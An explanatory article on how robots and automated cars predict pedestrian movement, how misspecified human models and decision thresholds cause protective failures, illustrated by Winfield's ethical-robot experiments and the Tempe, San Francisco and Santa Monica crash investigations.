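# How wrong models of human behaviour undermine machines that act to protect people

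## How does a machine use predictions of people to protect them?

Human motion prediction means estimating where a person will be over the next few seconds from what a machine's sensors have recorded of that person so far. Automated cars use it to decide when to brake for pedestrians, and mobile robots and drones use it to keep clear of people. The machine's *human model* is the rule or learned program that produces the prediction. A *protective intervention* is an action the machine takes to keep a person from harm, such as braking, blocking, warning or giving way.

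Machines need to predict people's movements because reacting to them takes too long. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, takes about 2 seconds and 14 metres to stop. In that time, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.8 metres, which is most of a traffic lane. If the car starts braking only when the pedestrian is already in its lane, it will often be too late. Slow machines need predictions too. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) tests a small quadcopter in a room where a person walks at about 1 m/s. The quadcopter flies at no more than 0.25 m/s, so it needs at least four seconds to move a metre, a distance the person walks in about one second.

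A person's safety depends partly on how well the machine predicts what they will do. Even with perfect sensors and brakes, a machine with a wrong model of human behaviour can brake when no one will be in its path, or fail to brake when someone will.

### The loop

The machine repeats the same steps over and over, often several times a second:

1. Sensors measure where the person is and how fast they are moving. Some systems also record which way the person's head points, or where the kerb and the crossing are.
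2. The human model turns these measurements into a forecast, which may be a single path, a set of possible paths, or a probability for each place at each moment.
3. For each action open to it, the machine computes what would happen if it took that action while the person moved as forecast, and gives the outcome a harm score.
4. A decision rule compares the scores and selects an action.
5. The machine begins that action, measures again and starts over.

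Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, assign each of the middle steps to its own software module. One module generates candidate actions. The next simulates their outcomes using models of the robot, the person and the surroundings. An evaluation module then scores the outcomes and can force or forbid an action. The evaluation module uses only these simulated outcomes, so an error in the model of the person carries over into the scores.

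Fisac and colleagues measure harm by the probability of collision. Their planner looks for the most efficient route to the quadcopter's goal that keeps the total chance of hitting the person over the whole plan at or below 1%.

Repeating the loop fixes only some errors. Each new measurement corrects the machine's estimate of where the person is, so small mistakes do not build up from one round to the next. But the machine still uses the same rule to predict where the person will go. If a person is walking in a curve and the human model can only predict straight paths, every new forecast will run off the outside of the curve, however often the machine measures.

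### Kinds of human model

*Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) sorts methods for predicting how people move into three kinds. Physics-based models apply explicit equations of motion, planning-based models account for where the person wants to go, and pattern-based models learn from recordings.

The simplest physics-based model is constant velocity. It assumes that people keep going as they are going:

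$$\mathbf{x}(t) = \mathbf{x}_0 + \mathbf{v}\,t$$

If a machine assumes that people keep their current speed and direction, it will predict that someone 3 metres from the kerb, walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, will reach it in 2 seconds and be 1.5 metres into the road after 3. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) reports that this simple model beat the neural networks of the time. The test used recordings of 1,950 pedestrians in five places and forecast 4.8 seconds ahead. On average over that period, the predicted positions were 0.39 metres from the actual ones for constant velocity and 0.44 metres for the best neural network that also predicted a single path. The comparison is now dated, but the robot planner in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) still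 uses the constant velocity model for pedestrians on straight paths.

Social force models, also physics-based, add the pedestrian's surroundings. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, treat a walker as if forces were acting on them:

$$\frac{d\mathbf{w}}{dt} = \frac{v^0\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{v}}{\tau} + \text{repulsion from people and walls} + \text{attractions} + \text{random fluctuations}$$

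Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the velocity the pedestrian prefers at that moment, $\mathbf{v}$ the actual velocity, $v^0$ the desired speed and $\mathbf{e}$ the direction of the goal. The constant $\tau$ sets how quickly the person gets back to the desired speed. In the simulations $\tau$ was half a second and the average desired speed was 1.34 m/s, so a typical walker starting from a standstill first accelerates at 1.34/0.5, or about 2.7 metres per second squared. Crowds simulated with this equation formed lanes in a busy walkway and took turns at a narrow door, much as real crowds do.

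A planning-based model starts from a goal. The common version is *noisily rational*: people mostly choose actions that serve the goal, and choose worse ones less often. If $Q(x,u)$ is the value of taking action $u$ in position $x$, the probability of the action is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$:

$$P(u \mid x) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strictly the person keeps to the goal. At $\beta = 0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the best action takes nearly all the probability. Fisac and colleagues count value as minus the distance walked in the step and minus the distance then left to the goal. Take a person 5 metres from a doorway who can step one metre in any of four directions. A step towards the door has value −1 − 4 = −5, a step to either side about −6.1, and a step back −7. The formula then gives:

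| $\beta$ | Towards the door | Left | Right | Back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 55.5% | 18.5% | 18.5% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Now suppose there is spilled coffee on the floor, an example from the same paper, and the robot's model contains no spill. The person will step around it. With $\beta = 5$, the robot has put that step at 0.4% on each side. (Fisac and colleagues therefore let the robot estimate $\beta$ from the person's movements.)

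Pattern-based models, or learned trajectory predictors, contain no explicit theory of walking. A program, usually a neural network, takes part of a person's recorded path as input, and training adjusts the program until its output matches how the path continued. Some predict one short step and use it as input for the next, while others predict the whole path at once. They can learn habits that no engineer wrote down, provided the recordings include them.

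### When no setting of the model fits

A forecast can fail for different reasons, which need different remedies. For example, a pedestrian walking along a pavement at 1.4 m/s may come to a crossing where some people turn onto the road and others walk on.

If half of them turn, and nothing visible beforehand separates the two groups, even the best possible model can only put 50% on each path. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares this random variation, or *aleatoric* uncertainty, to the toss of a coin. But if people slow down before they turn, and the machine's flexible learned model was trained on only four people who turned, its forecasts are poor because it has too little data, and another thousand recordings will improve them.

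The machine could instead use a constant velocity model. At the moment the person turns through 90 degrees, the model predicts that in 2 seconds they will be 2.8 metres further along the pavement. They will actually be 2.8 metres out on the crossing, so the error is $2.8\sqrt{2}$, or about 4 metres. More recordings would not reduce this error, because the model cannot represent a turn.

This is *misspecification*, where the true behaviour lies outside everything the human model can represent, so more data of the same kind does not fix the error. *DEUP* (2021), a paper on measuring a model's ignorance, defines it formally. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all predictors the model could become through training, and $f^*$ the best predictor anyone could build from the same inputs. The learner is misspecified if $f^* \notin \mathcal{H}$. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add $h^*$, the best predictor inside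 $\mathcal{H}$, and $\hat h$, the one training actually produces. More data moves $\hat h$ towards $h^*$, but only changing the model can bring $h^*$ closer to $f^*$.

Modern neural networks can represent almost any pattern in the inputs they receive, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that for very flexible models the gap between $h^*$ and $f^*$ more or less disappears. But if the inputs leave out the coffee on the floor, the sidestep appears random whatever network is used, and on the strict definition it counts as random variation. If an input records the spill, the same sidestep becomes learnable. As Hüllermeier and Waegeman say, which uncertainty counts as random depends on the setting. Whichever label is used, more recordings that omit the spill will not help protect the person in the robot's way.

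What makes misspecification awkward in practice is that it resembles noise. Many predictors output a position together with a spread, and engineers read the spread as the person's natural variability. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show that the learned spread also soaks up the model's own systematic error:

$$\text{learned variance} \approx (\text{systematic error})^2 + \text{true variance}$$

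If people's paths scatter by 0.1 metres and the model is off by 0.5 metres in a consistent direction, the learned variance is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26, a spread of about 0.51 metres. People then appear five times more erratic than they are, because the model's own error is counted as variation in their behaviour. Training several networks and checking whether they disagree is a popular safeguard, but it can miss this error. On an artificial curve-fitting problem, Jiménez and colleagues found a region where the networks were wrong but still agreed, so the estimate of the model's own uncertainty stayed low. The error came from training settings that favour smooth curves, so a model can have this problem even when it is able to represent the truth.

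Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that methods that keep a probability for every hypothesis can be used to work out which hypothesis is correct, but not whether any of them is. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table. Distance to the table is not on the robot's list of things people might care about, but an ordinary update will still raise the probability of something on the list.

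### When to intervene

Suppose the human model and the simulation together give a probability $p$ that the person will come to harm unless the machine acts. The machine needs a threshold for $p$ above which it should act. Medicine has a standard way to set such a threshold, which *The threshold model revisited* traces to Pauker and Kassirer. They looked for the probability of disease at which treating a patient and not treating them are equally good. The threshold for braking can likewise be set at the value of $p$ where braking and not braking are equally good.

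Let a needless intervention cost $C$, and let a needed one save $B$, after subtracting whatever the intervention itself costs. Take doing nothing as zero. Acting then gains $B$ with probability $p$ and loses $C$ with probability $1-p$, so it is worthwhile on average when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+B}.$$

The right-hand side is the *intervention threshold*. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same expression for medical treatment, with a "loss" and a "profit" in place of $C$ and $B$. One can also use the formula to infer people's values from their behaviour. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, which implies that he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

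A machine with a threshold can make two kinds of error. In a *miss*, it fails to intervene when it should, as in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated test car killed a pedestrian. In a *false alarm*, it intervenes when there is no danger.

If $C = 1$ and $B = 99$, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. If the true risk is 5% but the human model estimates 0.2%, the machine does not act. Over a hundred such situations, acting would have saved 5 × 99 = 495 units and wasted 95 × 1 = 95, so failing to act forgoes a net 400 units, or 4 per situation. If the true risk is instead 0.1% and the model estimates 5%, the machine acts when it should not. Over a thousand such situations, it saves 99 units once and wastes 1 unit 999 times, for a net loss of 900 units, or 0.9 per situation.

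A forecasting error does damage only if it moves the forecast across the threshold, so its size matters little. If the model had predicted 60% when the true probability was 5%, it would have been wrong by a factor of twelve, but the machine would have braked anyway. When the threshold is as low as 1%, the forecasts that matter most are of things people seldom do. In the example of the person walking to the door, changing $\beta$ is enough to cross that threshold. At $\beta = 1$ a step to the left has a probability of 18.5%, and the robot leaves room for it. At $\beta = 5$ the probability is 0.4%, and the robot flies through the gap.

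Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, reach a similar conclusion about cars that follow other cars. A fairly rough model of the driver in front can still produce normal-looking traffic. But if the modelled driver never reacts late or brakes too hard, an automated car that relies on the model will not be defensive enough. They advise modellers to concentrate on the parts of human behaviour that most affect the outcome.

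Real machines usually have more than two options. They can follow the general rule that *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out for classifiers, which is to calculate the expected loss from each decision and choose the decision with the lowest. Adding a mild option can justify acting at a lower probability of danger. Suppose the machine in the example can also brake gently, which prevents a loss of 60 when the danger is real and causes a loss of 0.2 when it is not. Gentle braking is then better than doing nothing once the probability of danger exceeds about 0.3%, and hard braking becomes better than gentle braking at about 2%.

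The mathematics does not determine $B$ and $C$. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes their ratio as subjective and likely to differ between clinicians and between patients. For robots, Fisac and colleagues leave the acceptable risk to the designers or operators, who have to balance safety against the robot's ability to move. If they allow too little risk, the robot can hardly move, because almost any spot might soon have a person in it.

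### A complete example

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, built the whole loop into a small wheeled robot and gave it somebody to rescue. Their starting point was a thought experiment in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible moves and scores each for harm, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's move | Harm to robot | Harm to person | What happens |
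|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

Under the decision rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that is least bad for the person. In this case, that action is the collision, which scores 4 for both of them.

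In the physical version, the hole was a virtual 60 cm square on a floor of 220 by 180 cm. Every half second, a simulator started from the robots' current positions and ran about 30 candidate actions, each for 10 seconds into the future. The "person" was a second robot of the same type that drove straight ahead and turned away from obstacles but could not detect the hole. The model of the person was about as simple. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, calls it "ballistic", meaning that it assumes the other party carries on in its present direction.

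With one proxy on the floor, the rescuing robot cut across the proxy's path and made it turn away every time. This showed that the loop can run fast enough to be useful, but it gave no evidence about people, because no person took part and the experimenters had programmed the proxies to move exactly as the human model assumed.

Then they added a second proxy, also heading for the hole, and deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between the two. In 33 runs, the robot saved one proxy 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, says there was clearly time to save one. The videos showed the robot setting off towards one proxy, switching to the other almost at once, and reaching neither in time. Small differences in starting positions and timing decided most of the successes.

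The decision rule caused this failure, not a wrong human model. Both proxies went where the robot predicted they would. But the robot compared its options again every half second, and its rule did not favour finishing what it had begun, so a tiny change in the scores could turn it around. Winfield later called a humanoid version of the robot "pathologically indecisive". A rule that kept to the first choice unless the other became clearly better would probably have saved one proxy in most of those 14 runs, without any change to the predictions.

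Winfield also describes a small failure of the opposite kind from the same laboratory, in which two robots approached each other head on. Each ran the loop and modelled the other as something that keeps going straight. In four of five runs they passed without trouble. In the other run, this wrong prediction led both to turn at the same moment into each other's way, and they sidestepped back and forth, like strangers on a pavement, before getting past.

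## What do crash investigations show about wrong predictions of pedestrians?

Automated cars record what their software detected, predicted and did, so investigators can often work out whether a crash involved an error of perception, prediction or response. A *perception* error is a mistake about the present, such as where a pedestrian is or whether an object is a person. A *prediction* error is a mistake about what someone will do next. A *response* error is a bad choice of action given the prediction, such as braking too late. US investigators have examined crashes of automated cars with pedestrians in Tempe (2018), San Francisco (2023) and Santa Monica (2026). Tempe is the only one of these crashes in which a wrong prediction of what the pedestrian would do clearly had a large effect on the outcome.

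### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at a point with no crosswalk. An Uber operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software labelled the woman and where it predicted she would go:

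| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the SUV's path |
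| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

When the SUV's radar first detected her, she was already in the road, about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead, and the SUV was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The software tracked an object at her position until the impact, but it never labelled her a pedestrian, and it took until 1.2 seconds before impact to predict that she would be fully in the SUV's path.

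To forecast an object's movement, the software first gave it a goal typical of its label. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane got the goal of travelling along that lane. The software then generated possible paths from this goal and the object's *tracking history*, the record of where it had been. But whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history and treated the object as new. Each new label in the table from 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before impact therefore comes with a forecast that she would stay still. If the label lasted a little longer, the software had some history again and predicted that she would move along the left lane with the traffic. She was walking across the lanes the whole time.

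Two choices in the design of the human model made this worse. First, the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict that such a person would cross, by extending their observed movement, but only if it had labelled them a pedestrian continuously. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Second, the software treated objects labelled "other" as stationary and did not count them as possible obstacles unless they were already directly in the SUV's path.

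The rule for "other" objects is a plain case of misspecification, because a model that assumes an object stays still cannot represent someone walking. Uber had not corrected either rule, although its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber even trained its operators to expect these pedestrians, but its software had no goal to represent the behaviour.

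Perception and prediction both failed here. A steady "bicycle" label would not have helped, because the software would have kept predicting that she would ride along the left lane. A steady "pedestrian" label might have helped, because the software could then have extended her observed movement across the road. But even the simplest human model, constant velocity, would have been good enough without the right label if it had used her earlier positions. She had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the SUV's lane at 1.5 seconds. The left lane was 13.6 feet (4.1 metres) wide, so she was walking at very roughly 1.7 m/s. From her position at 2.6 seconds, the model would have put her in the SUV's lane about a second later, with the SUV still a second and a half away.

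There was also still time to stop. The following estimate is a rough one made from the NTSB's figures, not a calculation by the NTSB itself. Uber's software could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and it could increase the braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second (a limit on *jerk*, written 5 m/s³). From 44 mph, or 19.7 m/s, the SUV would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. In that time it would have covered about 25 metres and slowed to 14.8 m/s. The remaining distance to a stop is

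$$\frac{14.8^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 16 \text{ metres},$$

which makes about 41 metres in all. The NTSB puts the SUV 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact at 3.9 seconds, so about 48 metres remained at 2.6 seconds. A correct forecast at that moment would have let the SUV stop with about 7 metres to spare, even within Uber's own limits. But the software would have had to start braking almost at once, because at that speed the SUV covered 7 metres in about a third of a second.

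### The second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where avoiding a crash required braking harder or more suddenly than the two limits allowed. The emergency triggered *action suppression*, Uber's term for a one-second delay in braking while the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

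If the danger remained after the second was up and braking within the limits could still prevent the crash, the software braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gently. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber told the NTSB it introduced action suppression because it feared that false alarms would lead to extreme manoeuvres. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be reasonable in experimental software that was expected to make mistakes. But it objected to the rule against hard braking when a crash was unavoidable, and found that this rule had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

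The threshold formula supports that objection. Once a crash is nearly certain, braking is very unlikely to be needless, so braking hard is worthwhile even if it only slightly reduces the speed of the impact. Uber's rule prevented hard braking in these cases. If the software's estimate of the danger was too unreliable to act on, that could justify the rule, but it would also be a reason not to let the software drive at 45 mph with so little backup.

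By the same kind of rough estimate, the SUV was about 21 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had started braking then, within its limits, instead of losing a second, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph, because the limit on jerk left too little time for the braking to build up. With the looser jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 25 mph. Better rules for responding could therefore have made the impact less severe, and perhaps survivable, but a correct forecast a second and a half earlier could have prevented it.

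### The operator and the official cause

Uber relied on the operator to catch errors like these. While the SUV was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a television show. Her last glance down began about 6 seconds before impact and ended about 1 second before. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

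Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought that the two systems' radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, in 20 versions with slightly different walking speeds and angles. In 17 of them, the car avoided the woman without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to get across. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system would probably have done somewhat worse. But every version had her walking in a straight line at a steady speed, which was closer to what happened than any path Uber's software predicted before the last 1.2 seconds.

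The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the software because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their growing complacency as contributing factors. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The wrong predictions appear in the findings, as a known limitation that Uber had not adequately managed, but not in the statement of probable cause.

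The NTSB reasoned that software under development will make errors, so a company that tests it on public roads needs other layers of protection for when it does. One can accept this and still conclude that the software's model of human behaviour put the woman in danger, and that the operator and the braking rules then failed to get her out of it.

Uber changed all three parts of the system. It added crossing outside a crosswalk to the goals the system could assign to a pedestrian, and it kept an object's tracking history when the object's label changed. It ended action suppression and allowed hard braking even when this could only reduce the force of a crash. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second person in each car and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds.

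Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. Uber reported that this version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time. But the new version contained other changes too, including those that improved its recognition of her, so the test cannot show how much the new crossing goal achieved by itself. Uber also said that false alarms had not increased after it ended action suppression. By then it was testing on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of how the software would have behaved at 45 mph.

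### San Francisco, October 2023

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 also involved an automated car and a woman crossing a road at night, but a different kind of error caused most of the harm that the car's software could have prevented. The car, which had nobody inside, belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the technical causes and published a partly redacted version of Exponent's analysis in a filing to a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

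The woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph, without braking first. She landed in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it set off again to pull over, with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

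Exponent traced the dragging to an error about her position. After a collision, the software chose its response partly by which side of the car had been hit. A frontal impact with a pedestrian should have triggered an emergency stop, but the software responded to side impacts by pulling over. It determined the point of impact from the person's last tracked position. That position came from lidar sensors, which measure distances with laser light, and just before the impact they detected little of her except one raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was meant to stop, but a map error put the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so the software kept trying to pull over.

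The car dragged the pedestrian because its software was wrong about where she was and had a rule that let the car move again without checking. A better model of human behaviour would not have prevented this, because she was stuck under the car and the decision to move did not depend on predicting what she would do. How the software classified her did not matter either, since Exponent found that after a collision it treated everything that was not a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian.

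The car had other evidence of her position. One of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs from the collision until the final stop, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not track them. The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was not turning in step with the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Koopman argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the rule for moving off was a separate failure. The car had recently recorded a pedestrian in the next lane and then lost track of her around the time of a collision, so Koopman says it should at least have waited for a remote operator's approval. Exponent's comparison with a human driver supports this argument, since an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

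On 7 November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, Cruise said the defect could make a car pull over after a collision when it should stay where it was. The recall did not concern the software's predictions of pedestrians.

A prediction error contributed to the earlier part of the crash. About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its forecasts for her and for the Nissan were already consistent with the two colliding. But the software only checked whether each of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they would hit each other, so it made no allowance for her being thrown into its lane. Exponent called this lack of anticipation a contributing factor. Models of this kind can predict a reasonable path for each road user and still fail to predict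 a collision between two of them and its effects.

It is less certain that better anticipation would have prevented the impact. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting the woman, but this is hard to reconcile with some of its other figures. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided her by starting to brake as late as 0.78 seconds before its own impact. Software that treated the first collision as a danger to its own lane would have had about 2.1 seconds to start braking.

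Koopman stresses a later chance to brake, when the woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. It was still physically possible for the car to stop in time, but it sped up slightly and did not send a braking command until 0.25 seconds before impact. The criticism is fair, because earlier braking would at least have made the impact less severe. But to avoid her altogether, the software would have had to react with no delay, because she landed at the last moment when braking could have worked. The 2.1 seconds before she landed were the more realistic opportunity, and using them would have required a prediction.

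A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent assumed that people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop from that speed. The total is at least 3.1 seconds, slightly more than the 2.9 available. An automated car can respond much faster, but that helps little if its software does not brake in response to a collision in the next lane.

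Koopman also criticises what the car did before anything had gone wrong. While the woman was walking across its lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its learned model predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman argues that the acceleration may still have broken a California rule that drivers must take care and slow down when approaching someone in a crosswalk. By speeding up based on the prediction, the planner also left less room in case she turned back or something else happened.

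### Santa Monica, January 2026

On 23 January 2026, an empty car operated by Waymo, another driverless taxi company, hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives only preliminary facts. At about 8:30 am, five cars were queuing at a stop sign on the other side of the road. The girl got out of the last car, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

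Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. If so, the car made no obvious perception error once she came into view, and it braked promptly. The NTSB has not confirmed the impact speed or published the car's forecasts. Its investigation was still open in September 2026, and it had not named a probable cause.

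If the car made a prediction error, it was of a kind that did not arise in Tempe. Before the girl appeared, the car's sensors had recorded no movement from which to predict her path. At that stage, a model could have protected her only by allowing for people the sensors had not detected, for example by treating a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time as a place where a child might run out. The car would then have had to slow down before detecting a child.

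This is close to the question that regulators are asking. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened its own investigation, asks whether the car used appropriate caution so close to a school during drop-off hours. It mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. (The notice describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB places it in the queue at the stop sign.)

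Waymo has defended its car by estimating, with a computer model, that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at that speed carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, because energy grows with the square of speed. If the estimate is right, the car's faster reaction spared her a much worse injury. *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*, published by the local news site *Santa Monica Next*, covers both this defence and calls for Waymo's suspension.

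But the comparison covers only part of what a good driver does. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes a method for modelling how quickly drivers respond once a crash is imminent. This kind of comparison tests reactions after the child appears and takes the car's speed as given, so it cannot show whether a careful driver who saw the school, the queue and the crossing guard would have approached at 17 mph.

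A rough calculation from Waymo's own figures suggests that the car could have avoided hitting the girl if it had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17 mph before she came into view. Braking with a given force over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Here the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph or less, so the square fell by at least $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$. The square root of 253 is about 15.9, so the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car approaching at 15 mph before it reached her. The lower speed would also have given her more time to cross. She had nearly made it, since she came from the car's left and its right front corner hit her. This does not make 17 mph unreasonable in a 25 mph zone.

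## In what ways can a model of a person be wrong?

Uber's software included no goal for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it could not represent what the woman in Tempe was trying to do. Other models of people leave out something in the surroundings that people react to, misdescribe how people choose, or are built from data in which some people hardly appear. Any of these errors can make a forecast wrong, and some also make the model more certain as it receives more observations.

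### A missing goal

Planning-based models often infer which goal on a fixed list a person is heading towards. The model starts with a probability for each goal and updates it using Bayes' rule after each step the person takes. It multiplies each goal's probability by how likely that step would be for someone heading there, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose the list contains only two goals, A to the left and B to the right, and a person walks straight between them towards a bus stop that is not on the list. The straight route fits A slightly better, so each step is 1.2 times as likely under A as under B. If the two goals start out equally probable, the odds after 20 steps are

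$$1.2^{20} \approx 38 \text{ to } 1,$$

and the model is 97% sure that the person is going to A. After 40 steps it is 99.9% sure. The person was never going there.

This happens because Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with each other. Suppose people can step in eight directions, and a straight step has a probability of 6% for someone going to A and 5% for someone going to B. Neither goal explains the path well, since a person choosing directions at random would step straight 12.5% of the time. But only the ratio of 6 to 5 affects the odds, so the model would assign A the same probability if the figures were 60% and 50%. After 20 straight steps in a row, the model still gives five more a probability of less than one in a million.

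Adding the bus stop to the list would fix this quickly, even with a starting probability of one in a million. If someone going to the bus stop has a 60% probability of taking a straight step, the bus stop's probability reaches about 94% after seven steps. But a goal that is not on the list has a probability of zero, which stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

A general result in statistics covers such cases. As observations accumulate, and under mild technical conditions, Bayesian belief settles on whichever available hypothesis has the smallest *Kullback-Leibler divergence* from the true behaviour. This divergence is the average, over what people really do, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the probability under the hypothesis:

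$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_u p(u) \ln \frac{p(u)}{q(u)}$$

The divergence is zero for a perfect hypothesis and grows as the hypothesis gives lower probabilities to what people do. The person in the example always steps straight, so the divergence is ln(1/0.06) = 2.81 for A, 3.00 for B and 0.51 for the missing bus stop. After $n$ steps, the odds of A against B are $e^{n(3.00 - 2.81)}$, using unrounded values. If the person keeps walking, this small difference therefore leads to near certainty in A over B, even though A is only the less bad of two bad hypotheses.

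### Checking whether any goal fits

One safeguard is to compare the listed goals with random choice. The 20-step path is more than two million times as likely under random choice as under goal A, which is a good reason to distrust the whole list.

Bobu and colleagues build a check of this kind into a robot arm that learns what a person wants from demonstrations or pushes. Engineers usually choose a fixed value for $\beta$, which represents how strictly a person keeps to a goal. This robot instead estimates $\beta$ together with the person's objective, and uses it to measure how well each objective explains what the person did. If $\beta$ is low for every objective, the right one is probably missing. In the example of the cup that the person wants closer to the table, the downward push looks strange under every objective on the robot's list. The robot can then detect that it cannot interpret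 the push, and avoid learning a wrong objective from it.

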